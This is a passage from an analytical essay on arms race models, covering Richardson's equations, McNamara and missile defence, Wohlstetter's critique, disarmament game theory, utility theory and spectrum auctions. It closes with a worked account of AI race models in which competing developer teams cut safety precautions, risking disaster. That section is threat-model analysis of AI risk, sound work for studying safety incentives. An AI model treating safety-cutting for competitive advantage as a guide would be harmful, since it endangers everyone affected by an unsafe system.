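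Richardson tested his model on the arms race between France and Russia and Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914, counting trade between the two alliances as negative armament. If both alliances react alike, adding the model's two equations shows that their combined spending should grow in proportion to its excess over a fixed threshold. Combined spending rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. With a threshold of about £195 million, the excess in successive years was £4.2 million, £9.8 million, £19.9 million, £43.7 million and £94.0 million, so it roughly doubled every year. Richardson was delighted with the fit. He wrote that foreign politics had then "a rather machine-like quality", in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016). By his reckoning, the race would not have started if the four governments had spent about £5 million less in 1909,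 or if the alliances had traded that much more with each other.

Four yearly increases are weak evidence for that conclusion. Germany spent slightly less in 1911 than in 1909 while France and Russia were spending more, and a single German jump accounts for over half of the last increase. Smith also pointed out that spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, without either side reacting to the other. Later attempts to estimate the equations have mostly been disappointing. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

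The result also depends on what countries react to. Richardson considered a version in which each country responds to the gap between the two arsenals rather than the size of its rival's. That version is always stable, and he rejected it because arms races do occur.

Richardson's equations don't represent countries as making choices. They contain no payoffs, so they can't show that a country would do better by behaving differently, and they have no Nash equilibrium. Strictly speaking, they are not a race model. A government in Richardson's model arms because its rival has armed, and would arm less if the rival had less, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma arming is its best choice whatever the rival does. This difference matters for policy because one-sided restraint can slow a Richardson race but is futile in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The economist Michael Intriligator derived similar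 equations from the optimal strategies of two sides in a nuclear war in 1975, but the main American debate over missile defence was already over.

### McNamara and missile defence

When he began as secretary of defense, Robert McNamara did not fear provoking an arms race. In December 1962 he told Kennedy that the United States should take any reasonable estimate of the strategic forces it required, "double it and buy it". But on 18 September 1967 he told an audience of editors in San Francisco that a build-up by either superpower would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either side intended, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) prints both passages.

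McNamara's immediate subject was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor meant to destroy incoming warheads. According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he argued that if the United States built a heavy ABM system, the Soviets would enlarge their offensive forces enough to cancel its advantage. He then announced a light system, directed against China. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, a press report of the speech, put the cost at $5 billion. He had privately advised President Johnson against deployment, even though, as the State Department's Office of the Historian records, he expected Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full system. The action-reaction argument may have helped keep the system small, but it did not prevent deployment.

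Documents from the preceding months show how McNamara reached this argument. In a secret discussion of missile defence, he reasoned that an American shield would reduce the number of Americans whom Soviet missiles could kill, and that Moscow would have to restore the figure to something like 80 million. The United States would then have to expand both its shield and its missiles. He foresaw two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion and leave neither better off. He was expecting the Soviets to respond to missile defence as his own department was already doing. A *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists the Pentagon's planned improvements to its own missiles, including devices to help them get past Soviet defences.

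This reasoning has a different structure from Richardson's. In McNamara's argument, the Soviet Union chooses its forces to preserve its ability to retaliate. The calculation requires casualty estimates and weapon costs but no reaction coefficients. Richardson's book had been in print for seven years by then, so it could have influenced McNamara, but there is no known route from the book to him.

The general idea also circulated long before the equations became famous. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the war that great armaments lead inevitably to war, and Richardson cited him. McNamara could also draw on the more recent example of the "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, which American officials had expected around 1960 but which never appeared. Wohlstetter, later his sharpest critic on this point, thought the shock of that mistake led to many of McNamara's generalisations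 about overreaction.

In June 1967 McNamara had made a similar argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused by the claim that missile defences were destabilising. Five years later the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which severely limited them. Its preamble states, as McNamara had argued, that such limits would help to curb the race in offensive arms.

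The action-reaction idea therefore reached a treaty after several years of public argument. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who served on defence science panels, wrote in 1969 of breaking the "action-reaction chains" behind the race. The strategist Colin Gray complained in a 1982 essay, reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021), that opponents of the ABM had "deployed" a simple and incorrect arms race theory between 1968 and 1970. They used an idea that resembled Richardson's, which is conceptual use at most, and closer to symbolic use for those who already opposed the system.

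Another plausible explanation for the treaty is that neither side could build a defence that worked. In a comment published alongside Wohlstetter's articles in 1974, the former Pentagon official Paul Nitze recalled that the Soviets had tested an interceptor against both aircraft and missiles, but gave up its anti-missile role after deciding that it could not cope with MIRVs, American missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. A government that has reached this conclusion gives up little by signing. The treaty also failed to ease the competition in offensive weapons, a hope expressed in its preamble. According to Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, the Soviet Union went on building a new generation of multiple-warhead missiles, and the Senate gave its approval only in return for an extensive American modernisation programme.

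### Wohlstetter's evidence against a spiral

Wohlstetter attacked the whole doctrine in two 1974 articles, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) and *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974). Believers in a spiral held that American planners regularly overestimated future Soviet forces, built too much in response and so provoked the Soviets to build more. Wohlstetter collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972, such as the February 1962 forecast of 350 to 650 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1967. Of the 51 forecasts he could check, the Soviets eventually deployed more than the middle of the range in 49 and more than the top in 42.

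Wohlstetter then checked whether American spending had spiraled upward. In 1974 dollars, the strategic budget had fallen from more than $19 billion in its peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the arsenal had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. Soviet strategic spending had risen steadily over the same period, and Wohlstetter thought it odd to speak of a race between rivals "moving in quite different directions".

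Wohlstetter's more fundamental objection was to the reasoning. A government that overestimates a threat may do nothing, because the threat looks too large to be worth countering. McNamara had refused a heavy ABM system for this reason. Governments also have other uses for their money. A 1958 study described a scenario in which the Soviets built 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West replied with half a million of its own. Wohlstetter pointed out that this reply would have cost more than the American national product. He wrote that the theory was a "portentous tautology" if its believers also counted cuts and inaction as "reactions".

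Richardson's equations are open to the same charge, because they can fit even the divergence that Wohlstetter found. If a country has so many arms that fatigue outweighs the pressures to build more, it can cut them for years while its rival's grow. Smith argued more broadly that the model leaves so much unspecified, including what x and y measure and over what period, that a researcher can adjust it until it confirms what he already believed.

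Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone replied that Wohlstetter had built a straw man. He had offered only one quotation for the belief in "invariable" overestimation, without saying who wrote it. They also accused him of being selective about which weapons he considered. American officials had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles but overestimated Soviet missile defences, multiple warheads and accuracy, and these were the forecasts they had used to justify American programmes. In his statement for 1967, McNamara told planners to assume that the Soviets would have some sort of ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s. The Soviets never extended the Moscow system to another city, but the United States had already approved its MIRVs.

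Nitze, who was sympathetic to Wohlstetter, recalled a forecast that the Soviets would deploy some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. They had deployed fewer than 100 of the first kind and none of the second. He agreed that the forecast was one reason for the American MIRVs. Here overestimation was followed by a build-up, although the Soviets also responded by cancelling a programme. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) strengthens the critics' point about quality. It reports that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet missile force could do in the 1970s, even after it had stopped exaggerating the number of missiles.

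Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, did not dispute the figures. In his reply, "Apes on a Treadmill", he argued that a lead in nuclear weapons was worthless, and proposed that the United States suspend many of its programmes and continue to hold back if Moscow did the same. The plan resembles strategies from repeated-game theory, but Warnke presented it without a model. In 1977 he became President Carter's arms control director and chief negotiator. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, was less hopeful about Soviet restraint, saying "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

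Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne often quote Brown's line. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), they found no evidence that American restraint had ever led others to hold back. They work for a research institute that supports nuclear modernisation, and many of the former officials they interviewed had run the programmes in question. Their best evidence comes from two studies done for the Pentagon. A history completed in 1981 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every sweeping generalisation, including both action-reaction cycles and theories of Soviet design. A 1995 study concluded that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, but that the size of their build-up depended mainly on the needs of their own defence industry. On this evidence, McNamara was right that each side's plans affected the other's, but he went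 too far in saying that they "necessarily" did.

### The disarmament agency's game theorists

Between 1965 and 1968, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress had created in September 1961, paid Mathematica, a firm in Princeton, for a series of game theory studies. According to O'Neill, Herbert Scoville, a senior ACDA official, urged the agency to fund this work. According to Sorin's *Reviews and Comments*, Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn brought together a group for the project that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler, Richard Stearns, John Harsanyi, Reinhard Selten, Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf. Four of these seven later won the Nobel prize in economics.

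The agency asked them to work on what Aumann, in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, calls the gradual disarmament problem. Two countries negotiate a series of arms reductions, but neither knows how much it would gain or lose from a given agreement. For example, giving up a hundred missiles may be safe if the rival has few but dangerous if it has hidden many. Each side must therefore learn from the other's behaviour over many rounds, while its own behaviour reveals what it knows.

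Aumann and Maschler began with a simpler case, in which only one side has a secret and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose that the two sides are playing either game A or game B, each with probability one half, and will play it many times. The informed side knows which game it is and chooses a row. The other side chooses a column. Both see the moves after every round, but the uninformed side does not see the payoffs. The numbers are the informed side's gains:

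| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A, top row** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game A, bottom row** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game B, top row** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game B, bottom row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed side makes the tempting moves, top in game A and bottom in game B, its first move reveals the game, and from then on the opponent can hold it to 0 by choosing centre in A or left in B. If it ignores what it knows and plays the same way in both games, the opponent will choose right, where gains in one game cancel losses in the other, and the average is again 0.

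The informed side does better by revealing part of what it knows. In game A, it chooses top with probability three quarters and bottom with probability one quarter, then plays that row in every round. In game B, it reverses the probabilities. An opponent who sees top believes that the game is A with probability three quarters. Against top, the opponent loses 3 on average by playing left and 1 by playing centre or right. The case for bottom is the mirror image. The informed side therefore gains 1 per round, more than it can get by revealing nothing or everything.

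Their theorem covers every game of this kind. Let p be the opponent's initial probability that the game is A, and let u(p) be what the informed side would earn per round by never using its information. Over a very long game, the most it can secure per round is Cav u(p), the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. In the example, u is 0 at one half but 1 at one quarter and at three quarters, so shifting the opponent's belief to either of those points raises the average to 1. If u is concave, the informed side should conceal everything. In a game of n rounds, it can exceed Cav u(p) by at most a constant divided by √n per round, because the opponent gradually learns the information as the informed side uses it.

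When each side has private information, as real arms negotiators all do, an endless game may have no value, meaning no single payoff that one side can guarantee itself and the other can hold it to. The last of the five main papers, from 1968, dropped the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. It showed that cooperation can be possible and better for both sides but still not be an equilibrium, because of incomplete information, mistrust and the chance to cheat. It also showed how the sides can reach agreements in stages, as one side sends signals or both generate a random outcome that neither can rig. No one fully described such agreements until 1985.

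There is no sign that any negotiator used these results. O'Neill judged the work too technical to influence even political scientists' models, and reported that studies of arms control did not use the approach until the late 1980s. As of 1990, nobody had compared game models of bargaining with what real international negotiators do. The reports also had few readers. Sorin, a mathematician who was eager to read them, got copies in 1978 only because he happened to meet a colleague who had them, and MIT Press did not publish the main papers as a book until 1995. The book then won a prize whose citation, reproduced in INFORMS's *Michael B. Maschler*, praises its profound influence on economic thinking.

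The agency's diplomats had already had to decide what to show an opponent before the contract began. Goodby, who took part in their work on the nuclear test ban, described it in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. In 1962 the agency drafted both a total ban and a limited one that exempted underground explosions. American and British negotiators kept saying they preferred the total ban, partly because the British thought the limited one would become negotiable only if the total ban looked achievable. Moscow accepted the limited ban in 1963, two years before the game theorists started work.

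## How did game theory become a general standard of rational choice?

Few people read the disarmament agency's reports, yet within twenty years game theory had become a standard tool in economics and common in political science and biology. Many scholars also treated it as an account of how any rational person, company or state chooses. They could do so partly because of a theorem about one person choosing among gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern treated briefly near the front of their 1944 book.

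### What the utility theorem proves

A ranking of outcomes is enough to identify a dominant strategy, but not to decide which risks to run. A government that prefers mutual restraint to a race must still decide how large a chance of falling behind to accept for the sake of restraint. That depends on how much better it thinks each outcome is than the next.

Many economists of the time doubted that it meant anything to say how much someone prefers one thing to another, since people can report only which of the two they prefer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, compared this with the early study of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not say by how much. They proposed to measure preferences by asking about gambles. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk could be offered a choice between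 a cup of coffee and a coin toss that gives him either tea or milk. If he prefers the coffee, it must lie more than halfway up his scale from milk to tea.

The same questions work for an arms race. An official with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma most wants to arm while his rival holds back, and least wants to hold back while his rival arms. We can give these outcomes values, called utilities, of 1 and 0. If he finds mutual restraint exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, its utility to him is 0.9. If he finds a race exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.3.

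The theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers will predict all his choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states it with four axioms. Completeness means that, of any two options, he prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if he likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, he likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if he ranks B between A and C, he finds some gamble that yields either A or C exactly as good as B. Independence means that if he likes B at least as much as A, he also likes a gamble that yields B with probability p, and otherwise C, at least as much as the same gamble with A in place of B.

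A person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that he always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ,

where the x's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Most of the proof follows from the official's answers. Continuity means that every outcome is as good to him as some gamble between the best and the worst. Independence lets him replace each outcome in a larger gamble with its equivalent. Mutual restraint is as good to him as a 90% chance of the lead, and a race is as good as a 30% chance, with falling behind as the alternative in both cases. An even chance of restraint or a race is therefore equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% chance of the lead and a 40% chance of falling behind.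 Any gamble can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility, and he prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

For race models, the gain over mere ranks is large. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger can sustain restraint if the probability of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here are two officials who rank the four outcomes identically:

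| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary lead (T) | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual restraint (R) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Race (P) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Solitary restraint (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of another round needed | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The first official would keep an agreement, but the second would break it at once unless nearly sure that the rivalry would continue.

### From "consistent" to "rational"

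The axioms require only that a person's preferences be consistent, not that he want the right things, so a saint and a gangster can both satisfy them. A person can also satisfy them without calculating anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", so it summarises his preferences and need not be a quantity of pleasure that he tries to increase.

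This let theorists call a choice rational without settling any dispute about happiness, duty or the national interest. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices without known odds by deriving a person's probabilities, as well as his utilities, from his preferences. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* considers theorems of this kind the most compelling argument that rational choice maximises expected utility. If the theorems' axioms are requirements of reason, then so is maximising expected utility, which follows from them.

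The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who has A but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each exchange and end up with A again. Independence is harder to defend. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In a version with 100 lottery tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with 33 chances of $2,500, 66 chances of $2,400 and one chance of nothing. The second is between 34 chances of $2,400 and 33 chances of $2,500. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. But the second choice is the first with 66 chances of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain money to prefer the 34 chances of $2,400 as well. Many of the people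 who violate independence here see nothing irrational in their answers, and some decision theorists agree.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed less for game theory than their successors did. They wrote that no satisfactory treatment of rational behaviour yet existed, and they doubted that people can always compare any two options. They also thought that people might one day use measurements of utility in everyday life, as they had come to use physicists' measurements of light and heat. The theory would then guide choices as well as describe them.

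The theorem also concerns only one person facing known odds, and a rival's decision cannot be treated as a lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that statistical assumptions cannot describe the actions of other people who are reasoning too. Their theorem can supply the payoffs in a matrix, but it does not show that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium. Unless each player has a dominant strategy, that conclusion requires a further assumption, such as that each correctly expects what the other will do. Someone can therefore accept the axioms and still reject a particular race model's prediction.

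### Patrons and textbooks

The armed forces had an early use for a single number that measured the value of an outcome. During the war, the mathematician Warren Weaver ran a panel of applied mathematicians. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub, 2016), a review of recent histories, describes how he proposed an index of "military worth" for an operation's gains and losses. Weaver's 1945 study referred readers to the pages on utility in *Theory of Games*, two years before the second edition supplied the proof. After the war, the Office of Naval Research, where Mina Rees directed the mathematics programme, paid for much of the academic work on game theory. It funded Albert Tucker's seminar at Princeton, which brought together John Nash, Lloyd Shapley, Harold Kuhn, David Gale and Martin Shubik.

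Von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered game theory as an alternative to the economics of their day, which treated each person as a Robinson Crusoe solving an arithmetic problem alone on an island. The Navy's mathematicians instead turned two-player games into a branch of optimisation, the search for the best use of given resources. By the 1960s systems analysis had displaced game theory at RAND, and games with many players had fallen out of favour.

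The Ford Foundation helped to bring game theory to opponents of the arms race, who then helped to make it a common language for discussing the subject. The foundation gave RAND a couple of million dollars around 1950, supported researchers at Chicago and Michigan from 1953, and founded a centre for the behavioural sciences at Stanford. *The Making of a "Science of War and Peace"* (Rangil, 2006) describes the year that the economist Kenneth Boulding and Anatol Rapoport, both pacifists, spent at the Stanford centre in the mid-1950s. They attended seminars by Luce and Raiffa, and read Lewis Fry Richardson's work on arms races on microfilm that his son had brought. In 1957 they helped to found the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* at Michigan, where the head of the political science department was so hostile that the journal had to start in the Department of Journalism. It soon published Schelling,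 and by the early 1960s it strongly favoured articles on game theory.

That same year Luce and Raiffa published *Games and Decisions*, the textbook that Schelling studied. They wrote for readers without advanced mathematics and showed that the vocabulary of game theory could be useful even when nobody could solve the game.

The political scientist William Riker was among those who saw game theory's potential. He wrote *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) while a fellow at the Ford-funded centre. He argued in it that when the winners divide a fixed prize at the losers' expense, every unnecessary ally reduces the others' shares, so well-informed politicians will form coalitions just large enough to win. He then built a political science department at the University of Rochester, whose graduates spread the method elsewhere in the discipline.

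### Games without reasoning

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. In a simple version of their model, two animals contest food that adds 2 units to reproductive success, while a serious injury subtracts 10. "Hawks" fight until one is hurt, while "doves" share with each other and run from hawks. Two hawks average (2 − 10)/2 = −4 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 2, two doves get 1 each, and a dove facing a hawk gets 0. These outcomes rank in the same order as in the game of chicken. If one animal in five is a hawk, both types average 0.8, and natural selection maintains that proportion. If hawks become more common, they injure each other more often and leave fewer offspring than doves.

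Maynard Smith called a population's state evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer can do better than the existing population. He didn't know Nash's work until a colleague, Peter Hammerstein, told him that his stable state was a Nash equilibrium. Animals reach this equilibrium without calculating anything. Some economists and political scientists later borrowed this version of game theory because it freed them from assuming that people are expert calculators.

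Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at Michigan, made the best-known use of this approach. He invited specialists in several disciplines to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, and published the results in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1980. The payoffs were 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Fourteen entries and one random program played matches of 200 rounds, so steady mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points per match. Rapoport's "tit for tat", the shortest program, won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. After announcing the result, Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit for tat also won.

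In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod concluded that a player should not defect first, should answer both cooperation and defection in kind, and should be easy to understand. This advice was more encouraging than the result of the one-round game and easier to remember than the condition for grim trigger. The tournaments prove less than their fame suggests. No strategy is best against every possible opponent, and tit for tat can never outscore the program it is playing. It won by doing fairly well against almost every program entered. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but when Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came twenty-fourth. Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two players using it misreads a single move, they take turns punishing each other until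 another mistake breaks the pattern. This would be a serious defect in dealings between governments that can't see clearly what the other is building.

### The auctions of 1994

Economists returned to game theory in large numbers in the late 1970s and 1980s. John Harsanyi had shown them how to model players who don't know each other's payoffs, so they could now analyse bargaining, price wars and auctions. In 1993 Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission to auction radio licences, which it had previously awarded through hearings and lotteries. The telephone companies hired auction theorists to argue for particular designs. Pacific Bell hired Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, AirTouch hired Preston McAfee, and the commission hired John McMillan.

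A licence for one region may be worth more to a company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region. If the commission sold the licences one at a time, a company would have to bid on the first without knowing whether it could get the second. The theorists proposed selling all the licences at once over many rounds, and closing the sale only when nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. But then each company would do best to wait and watch the others, so the bidding might never get going. Milgrom and Wilson therefore added a rule that companies must bid actively in each round or lose some of their right to bid later. The commission adopted the design, and in July 1994 it sold ten national paging licences in 47 rounds for $617 million.

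This is an instrumental use of game theory. The theorists predicted how bidders would exploit a set of rules, and the commission wrote different rules as a result. Nobody could solve the whole auction as a game, so the designers reasoned about parts of it and relied on laboratory trials for the rest. Several of the designers were paid by companies with an interest in the outcome.

The auctions were also an unusually favourable case for game theory. The commission set the rules, decided who could bid and could punish cheating. It could also safely assume that telephone companies wanted valuable licences at low prices. No authority sets the rules of an arms race, and analysts often disagree about what the rivals want. The success of the auctions is therefore little reason to trust a model of an arms race.

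### Three histories

Historians disagree about what spread through all these fields. Erickson (2015), in *The World the Game Theorists Made*, described game theory as a common, flexible language. He saw it as a collection of metaphors, notations and techniques rather than a single doctrine. In his account, "accidents of history" held the collection together, and each field took what it needed. Shubik told him that a theorist's choice among definitions of a solution was almost "an act of projection of self onto society". Jon Adams, in the British Society for Literature and Science's *Erickson, Paul, The World The Game Theorists Made*, took a less flattering view of the same history. He described game theory as an intellectual fad that disappointed one discipline after another and survived by being passed on.

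*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), which Erickson wrote with Lorraine Daston and four other scholars, describes a "Cold War rationality" that was broader than game theory. Its adherents thought nuclear decisions were too important to leave to ordinary judgment, and wanted to replace it with rules that anyone, or a computer, could apply mechanically. One of the book's main examples is the planning of the Berlin airlift. Air Force mathematicians working on such problems developed linear programming, a method for finding the best allocation of limited resources. By the 1980s, as funding and urgency declined, psychologists were documenting how far people fall short of such rules, and the participants had retreated into separate specialties.

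In *Deterrence*, a chapter of *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae (2015) argued that game theorists established a "strategic rationality" under which each actor pursues its own gain regardless of the effect on others. She argued that it displaced an older liberal idea in which people assure each other of their peaceful intentions and keep promises because they have made them. Under strategic rationality, a player in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to keep a promise to cooperate once the other player has cooperated. Amadae thought that this way of reasoning spread from nuclear strategy into economics and government, and the publisher's description of the book presents non-cooperative game theory as the code of neoliberal politics.

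Amadae's test case is Jimmy Carter, who took office hoping for disarmament but in 1980 signed Presidential Directive 59, which committed the United States to being able to fight and win a prolonged nuclear war. The historian Brian Auten had attributed the change to what Carter's advisers learned about Soviet power. Amadae attributed it to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who had introduced similar plans under Nixon in 1974. She saw this as the victory of prisoner's dilemma logic, because a player in that game wants the upper hand even when sure that the other will show restraint.

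Amadae's documents are better evidence of Schlesinger's influence than of game theory's. The memoranda she quotes discuss which targets to spare and which country would recover first, and officials could have wanted superiority without knowing any game theory. She also says Schelling chose the prisoner's dilemma over the coordination game as the best model of the nuclear standoff, but his model of surprise attack became a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk of an unintended attack was high.

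The other two histories also complicate Amadae's argument. Weintraub, following Erickson, reports that military planners lost interest when Nash reduced bargaining and alliances to non-cooperative games, because they most wanted to understand trust and power. If so, the part of game theory that Amadae considers most corrosive suited its military patrons least. Rapoport and Boulding are a further difficulty, since they used the same games to argue for disarmament.

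But calling game theory a "toolkit" makes it sound too neutral. Each field adapted the theory, but nearly always kept separate players, each with its own payoffs, and asked what each would gain by acting alone. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, describing Erickson's research, acknowledges that the theory linked disciplines but brought with it a "distinctly narrow conception of rationality, choice, and behavior". This supports part of Amadae's argument. A student who learns to begin every problem this way may overlook promises and shared identity without deciding that they are unimportant.

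The account of Cold War rationality best explains why so many people wanted a standard of rational choice. But it covers so much, including airlift schedules, the observation of small groups and Herman Kahn's scenarios for nuclear war, that the evidence for it is seldom about game theory itself, which most nuclear strategists hardly used.

Weintraub admired both books that he reviewed, and mentioned Amadae only for an earlier work. He valued them for replacing economists' heroic story, in which each discovery leads to the next, with one about patrons, institutions and chance. He predicted that economists would be dissatisfied with Erickson's refusal to judge whether game theory "worked", but thought that a historian should describe how an enterprise operated instead. Anyone asking about policy also needs some judgment of whether the theory worked. Weintraub cited game theorists' Nobel prizes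 as evidence of its role in economics and even in economic policy. The prizes show what economists admire, but the spectrum auctions are much better evidence of practical use.

### Is the standard too thin?

In his 1977 essay *Rational fools*, the economist Amartya Sen argued against equating rationality with consistency. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that economists give each person a single ranking of outcomes and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". Sen was particularly interested in commitment, which leads people to act against their own interests, even when those interests include sympathy for others. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, he proposed that moral judgment requires a ranking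 of rankings, so that a person can want one thing and think it would be better to want another.

Sen applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. If both players would like to cheat, but each acts as if he had the preferences of a coordination game and trusts the other to do the same, both cooperate and end up better off by their real preferences than two consistent maximisers would. Elsewhere he pointed out that consistency isn't enough for rationality, since a person could consistently do the opposite of what would achieve his aims.

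Defenders reply that the modeller, not the theory, decides what the players want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that expected utility theory doesn't require selfishness, and that a person who would die for his child can satisfy every axiom. The resentful first player in the RAND experiment of 1950 evidently cared about more than the pennies in the payoff matrix. Similarly, if breaking a treaty would trouble a government enough that it prefers mutual restraint to a lead over its rival, the modeller should write down a coordination game. Choosing a prisoner's dilemma instead means assuming that promises matter less to the players than the advantage of breaking them.

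This reply is logically correct, and it answers the charge that game theory proves people are selfish. But it also means the theory can't predict anything until someone specifies the preferences, and in practice modellers tend to choose whatever is easiest to count. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves assumed for most of their book that everyone wants money, and called their attitude to the question "mainly opportunistic". The reply also erases a distinction that matters to negotiators. A government that doesn't want to cheat and one that wants to cheat but feels bound by its word have the same payoffs in the model, though only the second may change course when a new leader feels less bound.

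Herbert Simon, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, raised a different objection, which changing the payoffs can't answer. He thought that people can't do the calculations. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, he believed that because information is costly and many consequences are unknowable, people "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough, often by following rules of thumb. He wanted economists to study how people reach decisions, and opened his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), by recalling that Alfred Marshall had considered economics a psychological science. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed that everyone knew all the physical facts of the situation and could do any calculation it required, and had left the problem of limited information and calculation to others. The designers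 of the spectrum auctions faced this problem when they couldn't solve the game they had designed.

Game theorists eventually used Simon's idea. *Simplifying Herbert Simon* (Sent, 2005) describes how Robert Aumann encouraged research on players with limited reasoning ability, because such players can reach solutions that theorists want but can't obtain from fully rational ones. For example, perfect reasoners always defect in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but in 1985 the mathematician Abraham Neyman proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players are simple machines that can't count the rounds.

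## Why do AI race models predict that competitors cut safety?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the literature on AI races. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to gain on the others by skimping on precautions. The teams are perfect reasoners, like the players in older game-theoretic models. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Later modellers have mostly changed one or two of its assumptions, and several of them gave the opposite advice.

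### The basic model

Each of n teams has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

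Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by 0.3, and that e is 0.6. If both took complete precautions, the leader would win and get a payoff of 1, and the follower would get 0.4. But the follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.7. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the follower would no longer gain by overtaking.

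If the leader's safety is s, the follower must go below s − 0.3 to overtake, so its expected payoff from overtaking is at most s − 0.3. Its expected payoff from accepting defeat is 0.4s. The two are equal when s is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.5, the safest level at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The leader then wins, with an even chance of causing a disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.2, half of what each would have been if both had taken complete precautions.

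For a lead of Δ, the same comparison is s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives

s = Δ/e,

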